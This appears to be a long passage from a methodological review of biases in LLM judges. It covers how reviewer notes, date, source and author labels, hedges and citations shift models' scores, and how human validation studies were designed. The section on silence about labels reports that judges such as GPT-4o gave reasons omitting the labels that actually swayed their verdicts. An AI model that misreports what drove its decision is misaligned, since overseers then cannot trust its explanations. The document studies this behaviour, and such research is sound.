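A judge that treats reviewers' opinions as evidence should give them the most weight when it cannot check the answer itself. But Llama-3.1-8B's scores dropped most on questions that look easy to check. The unfavourable reviewer note lowered scores by 2.46 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.13 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only 1.38 on the graduate-level questions of GPQA. This is some of the better evidence in the study that the judge gave the note too much weight, but it is not conclusive. Plain answers to easy questions may have started with higher scores and had further to fall, and the drop on school arithmetic, which is also checkable, was only 1.21.

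The judge treated two other cues more as it should treat evidence. The favourable revision note added 0.41 points on school arithmetic and 1.15 on GPQA, so it had more effect where the judge probably knew less. The "citation needed" tags lowered scores by 1.25 points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, but by only about 0.4 on arithmetic and common sense, where readers don't expect references. The extremist label had its largest effects, around 2 points, on SocialMaze and BBQ, which test social reasoning and social stereotypes. An extremist's answers to such questions may well be slanted. But the label also lowered scores by 0.55 points on arithmetic, where the author's politics don't affect whether an answer is correct.

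All seven judges lowered their scores for the unfavourable cues, by these amounts on average:

| Judge | Mean shift, unfavourable cues |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.935 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.870 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.853 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.685 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.545 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.360 |

These figures come from 2,700 of the questions. Over all 4,500, the average for Llama-3.1-8B is −0.70.

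The favourable cues had much smaller effects. Xu and colleagues report average gains from 0.02 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B, but these averages exclude the reviewer and identity notes, which lowered Llama's scores. With all seven favourable cues included, Llama's average gain over the full set of questions is only 0.07. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges start near a default score and penalise bad signs more readily than they reward good ones.

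GPT-4.1's low figure comes from the strict prompt, under which the model gave plain answers a mean score of 5.27. When the prompt asked only for a "fair" judge, the mean rose to 8.46 and the drop doubled to 0.745. Having the model reason step by step before scoring did not help, with drops of 0.350 under the strict prompt and 0.855 under the fair one.

All these judges are older and weaker than today's strongest models. The table suggests that better models react less, but that isn't enough to conclude that the effect will disappear as models improve. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, much newer models still followed a source that there was reason to trust, although those models were answering questions rather than grading.

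### Labels for source, date and author

A judge has more reason to believe a label that comes from the prompt than one that comes from the answer. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested labels in the prompt, with GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash as judges. The judges chose between two answers to the same question or two stories on the same theme. There were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark.

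After both texts, the prompt added a sentence about each. One "was written recently (in 2025)", for instance, and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers then swapped the labels, kept everything else the same, and calculated

$$\text{verdict shift} = \Pr[\text{first text wins} \mid \text{first is new}] - \Pr[\text{first text wins} \mid \text{first is old}].$$

On the ELI5 questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. For stories, GPT-4o's shift was 16 points and Gemini's was 4. With only 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts, which could easily be chance.

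This pattern is roughly what a reasonable judge would produce. For the questions, the judge was prompted to choose the better response "considering correctness and clarity", and a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date in a way that a story would not be. Still, the judge had both explanations and could have checked them for outdated claims. If an answer mentioned anything discovered after 1950, the label was plainly false.

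The source labels had similar effects. On ELI5, labeling one answer as written by a human expert and the other as of unknown origin shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points. With the label "human author" instead of "expert", the shift was 7 points. Expertise is relevant to correctness, so the direction is again sensible. For stories, labeling the author "human" rather than "LLM" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and Gemini's by 22. This would be reasonable only if there were grounds to expect better stories from people, and even then the label should add little once the judge has read the stories.

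*The Judge Who Never Admits*, from a team that includes the same three researchers, extends the design to six judges and adds labels describing the author. Its date results for GPT-4o are the same as the earlier ones, so the two studies are not independent. Its results for stories are below. Positive shifts favour the newer text or the educated author.

| Judge | Date: shift (points) | Date: mentioned in reasons | Education: shift (points) | Education: mentioned in reasons |
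|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Qwen's 74 points mean that swapping the words "educated" and "uneducated" reversed its verdict on at least 74 of the 100 pairs, so the writing can have decided at most 26. Schooling may predict how well people write, but it adds very little evidence about a story's quality once the judge has read the story. The only defence of these verdicts is that the judge had to choose. If it rated most of the pairs nearly equal, even a slight preference for educated writers would have decided many verdicts.

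Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect. Gender shifts ranged from −6 to +4 points and ethnicity shifts from −3 to +8, with no consistent direction across judges. Samples of 100 pairs could miss a small but unfair preference. Even so, the judges clearly responded much more to dates, expertise and education, which people commonly take as signs of quality, than to gender and ethnicity, which would be unfair to use. A judge that treats labels as evidence would show this pattern, but so would one that training had taught to disregard only gender and ethnicity.

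### What silence about a label shows

Each judge also had to give a brief reason for its choice. In the study by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judges never mentioned a label in their reasons and instead cited clarity, fluency or completeness. The six judges in the later study mentioned most labels nearly as rarely, averaging 10% on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench.

Some of GPT-4o's explanations in the experiment with dates were unfaithful. Swapping the dates reversed its verdict on at least 30 ELI5 pairs, but its explanations for those verdicts didn't mention the dates. In the remaining pairs, omitting the dates may have been accurate, because they may not have affected the verdict. A mention rate over all pairs therefore understates how often a judge acknowledges a label that affected its verdict, and a better measure would count only the pairs whose verdict changed.

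It doesn't follow that using the label was unreasonable. An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the verdict, and a cue deserves weight if it is evidence of quality, but either can be true without the other. Suppose a referee trusts a paper more because of where its authors work, but writes only about its methods. The referee's report is unfaithful whether or not the authors' workplace predicts good research. A judge that openly preferred a story because an educated person wrote it would be candid but mistaken about what makes a story good.

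Whether a judge mentions a label in its reasons does not show whether the label affected its verdict. On ELI5, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 46%, yet swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by 0 and −3 points. Both also mentioned the date in about half their reasons, but the date labels shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points.

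The format of the task also encourages unfaithful reasons. The prompt listed the verdict before the reason, so a judge that followed this order had already chosen when it began to explain. Someone who reads only explanations that leave out the date won't learn that it affected the verdict, and so has no reason to check whether it should have.

Tapwal found cases where a model's explanation changed but its verdict did not. Five small open models compared two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so they differed little in quality. Labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to older software that extracts sentences from the text.

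Even where the labels did not change the verdict, the judges explained it differently. Tapwal reports a distance of 0.75 to 0.81, out of a maximum of 1, between explanations with and without labels. These figures are better read as a sign that the wording changed a good deal, because a literal reading would make the explanations closer to opposites than to paraphrases, which is hard to believe of two comments on the same summaries. An explanation that changes while the verdict stays the same is a poor guide to what determined the verdict, but this does not settle whether the label deserved any weight. Tapwal notes that LLM summaries were often better than extracted ones, so a judge choosing between two nearly equal summaries could reasonably prefer the one with the LLM label.

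As with the reviewer notes, the verdicts suggest that the presence of labels had an effect that their content does not explain. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B preferred the first candidate in 540 of 1,000 comparisons. When that candidate had the LLM label, Gemma chose it every time. If Gemma was responding to what the labels said, swapping them should have moved it towards the second candidate, but it still chose the first 800 times. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose the first candidate in all 1,000 comparisons under either labelling.

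Tapwal reduced the effect by making the judges write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score from those notes alone. Under this method, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons, and the labels hardly affected their verdicts. Of the 100 pairs that two people checked, one person called 94 ties and the other 92.

### Hedging words

A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" is part of the answer itself and can carry information about whether the answer is correct. If a model hedges more often when it is wrong, a reader who cannot check its answers should trust the hedged ones less.

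*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked judges to mark answers to factual questions right or wrong, with a reference answer in the prompt. GPT-4o had added hedges or confident phrases to the answers without changing their content. On correct answers originally written by GPT-4, hedging cut the share that Llama-3-8B marked right from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4o's share fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Confident phrases had much smaller effects. These judges are now far out of date, so the numbers are of historical interest, but the case is unusually clear because the judges could check each answer against the reference.

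This case is clear because the judge has a reference answer. Once the judge can see that an answer names the right person, the author's doubts don't affect whether it is correct. Human judges given the same task were about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%).

In a second test, the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response without a reference answer, so a hedge could have been of some use as evidence. Hedging the correct response lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 93.3% to 88.3%, a smaller effect than in the first test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, but GPT-4o did not react most strongly where the hedge was most informative.

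A judge of overall quality could reasonably penalize an unnecessary hedge for making an answer less useful, or reward a warranted one for making it more honest. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger GPT model of a pair won 58.6% of comparisons against the weaker one, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. A penalty this large is unlikely to be right for both kinds of hedge. Using this judge to supply rewards would train models to leave out hedges even when they are warranted.

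### Citations

Citations can more plausibly count as evidence than most cues, and a criterion can include them explicitly. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, told their judges to assess "appropriate use of citations" along with relevance, accuracy and clarity. They used 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions from a collection called SciArena and 169 from another called ResearchQA. Researchers who could consult the cited sources had already picked the better answer in each pair. The four judges were all open models and could not consult the sources.

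Hou and colleagues then estimated how each feature of the citations was related to an answer's chance of winning, controlling for the answer's length and the distinctiveness of its content. In SciArena, an answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win with the human experts and 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win with the LLM judges. This difference could be reasonable, because diverse sources suggest wide reading, and that clue is more useful to a judge that can't open the sources than to an expert who can. But the estimates are correlations, and answers with diverse citations may be better in ways that the analysis missed.

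People and judges differed more over mismatched citations. In some ResearchQA answers, a numbered citation had no entry in the reference list, or an entry had no citation in the text. One standard deviation more of these mismatches lowered the chance that the human experts preferred an answer by 10.1 percentage points. The LLM judges showed no comparable penalty, although they could have noticed the mismatches without access to the sources. If the result from these 169 pairs is reliable, the judges ignored a cue they should have used.

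Hou and colleagues also changed the reference list, but not the text, of one answer in each pair. When the references had false years or scrambled titles, all four judges became 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer the altered answer. This is reasonable, since a faulty reference is a flaw in the answer and may be a sign of invention. The sizes of the drops are harder to defend, because wrong past years lowered preference by 2.7 to 9.2 points more than future years did, even though a future date is obviously wrong and a wrong past date is obvious only to someone who knows the paper. The random past years may have made the sources look old, but the same judges showed no significant preference for newer citations in SciArena.

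An answer lost only 2 to 4 points when the web addresses were swapped among its references, and the effect was statistically significant for just two of the judges. This may be the worst of the four alterations for a reader who wants to check a claim, because the links lead to the wrong papers. A judge that cannot follow links is unlikely to notice the swap unless the mismatch is visible in the address itself.

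## What human ratings show about the markers

A marker that moves a judge's score may be working as evidence, and Xu and colleagues turned to human raters to find out. They grant that a note about dissatisfied reviewers is a kind of peer rating, and that a "citation needed" tag has a bearing on how well supported an answer is. If competent people also marked such answers down, they reason, the judge's lower score would be a rational response. Their argument runs as follows:

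1. Competent raters do not mark an answer down because of the marker.
2. The judge does.
3. So the judge gives the marker more weight than it deserves.

The conclusion also needs a premise that Xu and colleagues leave unstated, namely that competent raters give the marker the weight it deserves and that the marker deserves the same weight in the judge's position. The second premise is established by the judge's score shifts, which range from −0.57 to −1.56 for the unfavourable versions of these markers. The first premise and the unstated one depend on how the raters worked.

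### The protocol and its results

Xu and colleagues first had human raters check the length and tone rewrites, since the language model that changed the prose might have damaged it. Six computer science graduate students rated 250 pairs of each kind, with three students rating each pair. The researchers then extended the study to four kinds of marker: reviewer notes, citations, author identity and revision notes. For each kind, three graduate students from the same department rated 250 pairs drawn from all nine benchmarks.

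The raters compared the altered answer with the original on factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality. They used a five-point scale on which 1 meant "much worse", 3 "equivalent" and 5 "much better". Overall quality got the lowest mean for every marker, but even those means were close to 3. The table compares these means with the shifts of Llama-3.1-8B for the unfavourable versions, expressing each change as a share of its scale's range (4 points for the raters, 9 for the judge).

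| Marker | Raters' mean, overall quality | Raters' change, % of range | Judge's change, % of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer note | 2.97 | −0.75 | −17.3 |
| Citations | 2.96 | −1.0 | −8.8 |
| Author identity | 2.98 | −0.5 | −10.4 |
| Revision | 2.99 | −0.25 | −6.3 |

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true mean were exactly 3. A non-significant result is weak evidence that the mean is 3, because a small study can miss a large difference. For example, if five pairs had a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.55, the drop of 0.4 would be sizeable but not statistically significant.

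An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is negligible. The researcher first chooses a margin, below which a difference counts as negligible. Xu and colleagues chose 0.30, so they had to rule out a true mean of 2.70 or lower and a true mean of 3.30 or higher. This takes two one-sided tests, and both must succeed to establish equivalence.

The length rewrites had the lowest overall mean in the whole study, 2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.55 across 250 pairs. The standard error, which measures how far the mean would typically vary from sample to sample, is

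$$\frac{0.55}{\sqrt{250}} \approx 0.035.$$

The ordinary test divides the distance from 3 by this figure:

$$t = \frac{2.94 - 3}{0.035} \approx -1.73,$$

with a *p*-value of 0.086, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The equivalence test measures the distance from each limit instead. The mean is about 6.9 standard errors above 2.70 and 10.3 below 3.30, so chance is a very poor explanation of either gap.

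The two tests check different things. If 1,000 pairs had produced the same mean and standard deviation, the drop of 0.06 would have been clearly significant but still well inside the margin. The raters may well have found the rewritten answers slightly worse.

For the markers, Xu and colleagues report means and *p*-values but no standard deviations, though the *p*-values limit how large the standard deviations could be. For reviewer notes, the mean was 2.97 and the equivalence test gave a *p*-value below one in a billion, so the standard deviation must have been under about 0.7. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is therefore no wider than 2.88 to 3.06. By the same reasoning, all four markers would have passed the equivalence test with a margin half as wide.

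The statistics therefore support the first premise about as well as 250 pairs could. They are weaker evidence of how other people would have rated the answers, because the calculation treats the pairs as the sample, and for each marker the same three people from one department rated every pair. If those three shared an understanding of the task, such as "ignore the note", it would affect the ratings of every pair, and readers could not tell from the *p*-value.

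### Two versions at once, or one at a time

The raters saw both versions together and could see that the prose was the same. The judge scored each version in a separate run.

This difference undermines the argument more than any other. A rater who completely believes the reviewer note might lower her estimate that the answer is right from 75% to 50%, as in the earlier worked example. But the plain version contains the same answer, so she should give it a 50% chance of being right too. When asked to compare the two versions, she chooses 3, "equivalent", as does a rater who thinks the note is worthless.

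A judge that reasoned exactly like the first rater would put the plain answer at 75% in one run and the marked answer at 50% in the other. Its score would fall even though it had made no mistake. The ratings near 3 are to be expected whether or not the note is good evidence, so they cannot show whether it is.

Of the four dimensions, only overall quality could have depended much on the marker. Factual consistency, one of the other three, was defined as whether the altered answer preserves the original's factual claims, and an answer with the same prose preserves them.

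A side-by-side comparison is the right design for the length and tone rewrites, because the wording differs and a rater who sees both versions is more likely to notice a lost fact. Using the same design for markers is a problem, because the question there is what a reader should infer from a note rather than whether an edit has damaged the text.

The human ratings make it unlikely that the judge's scores fell because the markers made the answers worse to read. A stray note can be a flaw in its own right, and "citation needed" tags in the middle of a sentence are ugly, but on average the raters barely marked the answers down for this.

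Xu and colleagues have a stronger case if the criterion is the quality of the answer's own text, which is the more natural reading of a prompt to rate "the response". Both versions then deserve the same score because the answer's wording is identical, so the judge's shift is an error, but human ratings aren't needed to show this.

### Different scales

The equivalence margin of 0.30 points is 7.5% of the raters' range, which is larger than the judge's shift for the "raw AI output" note, at 6.3% of its own range. If the raters had lowered their ratings by the same share of their scale as the judge did, their mean would have been about 2.75, and Xu and colleagues could still have declared the versions equivalent. Passing the test is therefore not enough to show that the judge reacted more strongly than people did.

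The means are much better evidence than the test result. The raters' change for the revision note was 0.25% of their range, and their largest change for any marker was 1%. Taken at face value, the judge's changes were about 9 to 25 times as large as the raters'.

These ratios should not be taken literally, because the two scales measure different things. The judge rates an answer from very bad to exceptional, while the raters compare two versions of the same answer. A rater who chooses 2 considers the altered version worse, but nobody knows how many points on the judge's scale that equals. Still, no plausible conversion would turn the raters' average response into a drop of 1.56 points out of 9.

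### Which versions the raters saw

Xu and colleagues do not specify whether the raters saw the favourable or the unfavourable version of each marker. They probably used the unfavourable versions, since they discuss that wording and compare the ratings with the drops in the judge's scores for it. If they mixed the two, real but opposite responses could cancel out in the mean. For example, if the raters had marked half the answers up by 0.5 for good reviews and the other half down by 0.5 for bad ones, the mean would be exactly 3, and the standard deviation could be small enough to fit the reported *p*-values.

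Xu and colleagues report a kappa between 0.66 and 0.74 for the markers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is reassuring that the raters did not simply choose 3 every time, since kappa can be that high only if some pairs received other ratings and the raters largely agreed on which ones. But the prose in each pair was the same, so it is unclear what they were agreeing about. Some of the notes may have been favourable and others unfavourable.

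It is also unclear which tone versions the raters saw. In the emotional version of the moss answer, the man lies on "wretched, damp moss" in a "miserable forest". If the raters gave answers like that a mean of 2.97 for overall quality, they were very lenient. If they saw only the scholarly versions, their ratings don't apply to the emotional ones.

Xu and colleagues also left out the source labels, reasoning that earlier papers had documented their effect and that they were not central to the findings. Even if the labels' effect on judges is well documented, the human study was meant to test whether people respond too. The omission matters because "GPT-2" is among the most plausibly informative markers, but it weakens the main argument less because the judge's shift for that label was only −0.38.

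### When ignoring a cue is a mistake

Even if the raters had scored the versions separately and still ignored the markers, the judge's response would be excessive only if the raters were right to ignore them. People can underuse evidence. Suppose a computer science student cannot solve a graduate-level chemistry question and sees a reliable report that four in five reviewers rejected the answer. The student would be making a mistake by ignoring the report, and a judge that lowered its score would be doing better.

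The raters also had information that the judge lacked. After a few dozen pairs, anyone would notice that the notes came from a template and were attached to good and bad answers alike, and from then on it was right to ignore them. The judge received one prompt at a time, so it could not have detected this pattern.

Xu and colleagues have a much stronger case on easy questions such as the moss one, because reviewers' opinions should count for almost nothing there, however the answers are presented. The judge's larger drops on these questions are better evidence of over-response than the ratings are, although a small model may have been less sure of the answers than a person would be.

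### Giving people and models the same task

One way to avoid the mismatch is to have people and models judge the same pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features of the answers themselves: length, structure such as bullet points, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. The study compared the two rewrites with each other so that both texts carried whatever traces rewriting leaves. For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Three LLM judges also chose between the two answers, and four reward models scored each one. Reward models are trained to give answers numerical scores, which are used to train other models.

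People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of the pairs, and the reward models did so in 60.1%. People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of the pairs, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. People were evenly split on flattery, while the LLM judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The reward models chose the vaguer answer in about 61% of the pairs, much more often than people did.

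If we judge bias by what people prefer, the gaps for length and jargon are signs of bias. The lack of a gap for structure counts against calling that preference a bias, since a judge can strongly favor a feature and still match people.

Even so, the results depend on who the raters were. For four of the features, they were fluent English speakers from the United States and Britain, recruited on Prolific. The prompt for adding jargon specified language suited to "a technically proficient audience", so these raters may have rejected answers that specialists would have liked. The people who voted on the flattering answers were not the users whose opinions the answers praised. For vagueness, where the questions needed expert knowledge, the three raters were also authors on the paper and knew what it was about.

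The votes on individual pairs were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, after removing pairs with no clear winner. Three people choosing by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so their agreement would average 75%. Actual agreement was 71.9% for length, 74.1% for flattery, 77.3% for jargon, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. For length and flattery, the majority vote on a given pair is therefore not much better than a coin toss, although the overall preference for shorter answers is probably real.

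Noise in the human votes affects another of their measures, the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority. This share averaged 39.4% for the reward models, but a second panel of people might disagree with the first almost as often. The overall preference rates are safer evidence because errors on single pairs tend to cancel out in them.

Human preferences also change with the material. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data and treated the labels as human choices. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the controlled pairs. They suggest that a feature is more noticeable in isolation than alongside many others, as it appears in ordinary data. The answers with jargon may also have been better in other ways.

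When only one of the two answers in the training data was structured, people preferred it 65.5% of the time, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. Structure would therefore help a judge that knew nothing else about the two answers predict which one people preferred. The controlled pairs keep the content the same, which removes most of that value. A judge that still favours structure in those pairs has learned a real correlation but is mistaken to apply it where it no longer holds.

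### Votes that surface form can predict

When developers validate a judge, they usually check how often it agrees with human votes. This check is less informative if a predictor that doesn't understand the answers could also pass it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested this with simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting, short strings of characters and the number of hedging words. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for which people voted between two models' answers, one such predictor matched 67.4% of 2,575 human votes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

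People may have been swayed by length and layout, or better answers may tend to look different, for instance because a stronger model gives fuller explanations. The researchers could not separate these two possibilities, so the result does not mean that people voted for the wrong answers. If length and layout did sway them, a judge trained or selected to match their votes will pick up their biases, and its agreement with humans will make those biases look like accuracy.

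On either reading, 67.4% is a better baseline than 50%. The paper defines a label set's validation power as the rate at which people agree with the labels minus the rate a surface-only predictor achieves. If people agreed with one another on 80% of votes (an invented figure), the validation power would be 12.6 percentage points. A judge that matched 70% of the votes would then be only 2.6 points above the surface-only predictor, and would have shown very little ability beyond reading the layout.

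The predictors matched some human labels much better than others. When they saw one answer at a time, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.300 with MT-Bench's labels but only 0.068 with those in HelpSteer2, a collection in which people rated answers individually. The cues also seem to be partly specific to each label set. A predictor trained on one set did much worse on another, although only 2 of the 20 possible combinations had labels similar enough to test.

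### A different scale or a different quality

Even where human ratings are sound, a judge may disagree with them because it sees the same differences in quality but scores more strictly, or because it is responding to something else. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases with a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability separately from the difficulty of the exam.

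The method assumes that each answer has a hidden quality $\theta$. The probability that the judge gives it a score of at least $k$ is

$$P(\text{score} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}.$$

The threshold $\beta_k$ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of $k$ or higher, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the judge distinguishes answers near that threshold. Suppose two judges with $\alpha = 2$ rate an answer of quality $\theta = 0.5$, and the threshold for a score of 4 is 1 for the strict judge and 0 for the lenient one. The answer has a 27% chance of getting at least a 4 from the strict judge and a 73% chance from the lenient one, so the judges can agree about its quality and still give it different scores.

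Choi and colleagues first test whether a judge is consistent when its prompt changes in trivial ways, with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. A judge passes if its measurements vary by less than 10% between prompts and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences instead of estimation error. Its estimates should be compared with human ones only if it passes. None of the seven judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but failed on their coherence.

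For all seven judges, the estimated quality of summaries rose steadily with the human score, though at different rates. Choi and colleagues interpret the different rates as a difference in scale. For edited images, estimated quality sometimes stayed level or fell as the human score rose, which suggests that the judges were assessing something different from what people assessed. Correlations with human scores were between 0.2 and 0.5 on the text tasks and close to zero on the image tasks.

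The contrast is useful, but interpreting the image result breaks the method's own rule. A judge's agreement with people should not be interpreted on tasks where the judge fails the consistency test, and every judge failed it on every image task. On the text tasks, the correlations are only 0.2 to 0.5, so the judges may well also be assessing something different from what people assess.

For the markers, the method could help put human and judge ratings on comparable scales, but it would not find the bias by itself. A judge that lowers its score for every bad-review note, however the prompt is worded, is consistent, and the model would count the note's effect as part of the answer's hidden quality.

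### Validating the comparison

A high rate of agreement with people can also hide errors in the comparison a study is making. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects answers, half of them plain and half with a marker. It agrees with people on 95% of the plain answers, and its errors are evenly split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. It agrees with them on 85% of the marked answers, and all its errors are wrong rejections. Overall agreement is 90%. But the judge accepts 15 percentage points fewer of the marked answers than people do, while its acceptance rate for plain answers matches theirs, so the measured effect of the marker is off by the full 15 points.

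Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. In condition $j$, let $p_j$ be the true share of positive cases, $\alpha_j$ the false-positive rate and $\beta_j$ the false-negative rate (these symbols are unrelated to those in the scoring model above). The scorer's net error is

$$b_j = \alpha_j(1 - p_j) - \beta_j p_j,$$

and the measured difference between conditions $a$ and $c$ is wrong by exactly $b_a - b_c$. Errors that are equal in both conditions cancel out, however large they are. Small errors can do damage if they run in opposite directions.

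Crayton's example uses questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists. Six models answered them under six prompts, some of which pressed for a direct answer, and an automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's marks matched the reference labels 92.4% of the time. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.916 out of 1.

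The false-positive rate, however, ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. In 48 responses per prompt, the scorer counted 7 unsupported claims too many under the prompt with the highest rate and 2 too few under the one with the lowest, so a comparison between the two would be wrong by almost 19 percentage points. These rates are rough because the samples are small, and a formal test did not rule out equal false-positive rates.

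A second sample gives firmer evidence because it used the same 300 combinations of model and question under each prompt. According to the automatic scorer, a prompt that expressed certainty produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. According to the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction. Crayton tried to correct one of them with the error rates from the first sample, but the corrected estimate was too uncertain to use, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7 points.

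The reference labels came from another language model, so the example shows that two scorers can disagree about a comparison, but it doesn't show which is right. The formula holds no matter who supplies the labels. Crayton advises defining the comparison and an acceptable error in advance, labeling the same cases in both conditions, reporting errors separately for each condition, and testing the difference itself. He also warns that no correction can help if the two conditions measure different things.

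Xu and colleagues had people assess the relevant comparison, marked against plain, which is better than reporting how often the judge agrees with people in general, but the people and the judge were not making the same comparison.

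## Explanations that the marker experiments leave open

Human raters barely reacted to the markers, but they saw both versions of each answer side by side, so we can't tell from their ratings how much weight a marker deserves. At least six explanations for why the judge lowered its scores fit some of Xu and colleagues' results, and several could be true at once.

1. Unwarranted deference: the judge adopts the opinion in the note without good reason. Its score should follow the note even when the source is poor or the answer is easy to check.
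2. Reasonable inference: the judge cannot tell how the note arose and treats it as a probable report from real reviewers. Its score should follow the note most closely when the source is good and the answer is hard to check.
3. Grading the note: the judge treats the note as part of the answer and marks the whole text. Moving the note outside the answer should restore the score.
4. Suspicion: the judge distrusts an answer that advertises itself. Praise should lower the score.
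5. A penalty for odd text: any stray addition lowers the score, whatever its content.
6. A stronger reaction to bad news: praise and criticism both move the score, but criticism moves it further.

Deference and inference are especially hard to tell apart because they may be the same process at different strengths. Shapira and colleagues describe factual sycophancy as updating towards a user's beliefs by more than their value as evidence justifies, and they say that separating it from useful updating remains an open goal. On that definition, both can shift a score in the same direction, so telling them apart requires deciding whether the shift was too large, which depends on the information available to the judge.

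### Whether the note is part of the answer

Xu and colleagues' prompts make it quite likely that the judge graded the note. All four printed versions place the note between the lines that mark the start and end of the response, so a judge that follows the prompt literally should treat it as part of the response. A sentence about reviewers does not help explain why the man is in a forest, so a strict judge might deduct marks for it.

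This would explain why both reviewer notes lowered the score, but not why the revision note raised it. The revision note is in the same place, also in square brackets, and is just as useless to someone who wants to know where the man is. The judge must therefore have given some weight to the claim that the answer had been "professionally refined".

For the citation marker, the judge may even be right to grade the note. The altered answer ends with a statement that no cited source supports its claims. If that statement is part of the answer, it undermines the answer's own argument, and a lower score is reasonable.

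The printed prompts also have no place for the question. If they are complete, the judge received an answer ending in "(B)" but not the options themselves. It could not have checked even the moss answer properly, so the reviewers' opinion would have been much more useful to it than to a reader who saw the five options. The large drops on easy questions would then be much weaker evidence that the judge overreacted. The code and configuration files that Xu and colleagues promise to release should show what the judge received.

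### Separating a note's presence from its content

The favourable and unfavourable versions of a marker share a format and a position but differ in content. One can use this to estimate how much of the shift comes from having a note at all, but only with the strong assumptions that the effect of having a note and the effect of its content add, and that praise raises the score by exactly as much as criticism lowers it. Xu and colleagues do not make this calculation.

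Let $c$ be the effect of any note and $m$ the effect of its content. For the reviewer notes,

$$c + m = -0.46, \qquad c - m = -1.56.$$

Half the sum of the two shifts gives $c = -1.01$, and half their difference gives $m = 0.55$. The same calculation for the identity and revision notes gives these figures:

| Marker | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Common to both | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
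| Reviewer note | −0.46 | −1.56 | −1.01 | ±0.55 |
| Author identity | −0.19 | −0.94 | −0.565 | ±0.375 |
| Revision note | +0.77 | −0.57 | +0.10 | ±0.67 |

On these assumptions, about two thirds of the score drop for bad reviews would have occurred with any reviewer note. Deference and inference would then not explain most of the drop, since neither gives the judge a reason to lower its score when the review is good. The drop fits better with the judge grading the note itself or penalizing odd text.

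The revision notes are evidence against a fixed penalty for odd text, because the effect common to both versions is slightly positive. The identity figures are harder to interpret because the two versions are not opposites. The supposedly favourable note describes the author as an LGBTQ+ advocate, which is no reason to expect a better answer. It lowered scores by about half a point on SocialMaze and BBQ, the two social benchmarks, but by only about 0.1 on average elsewhere. On social questions, the judge may have treated either label as a sign of a partisan author. If so, some of the common effect is a response to the notes' content.

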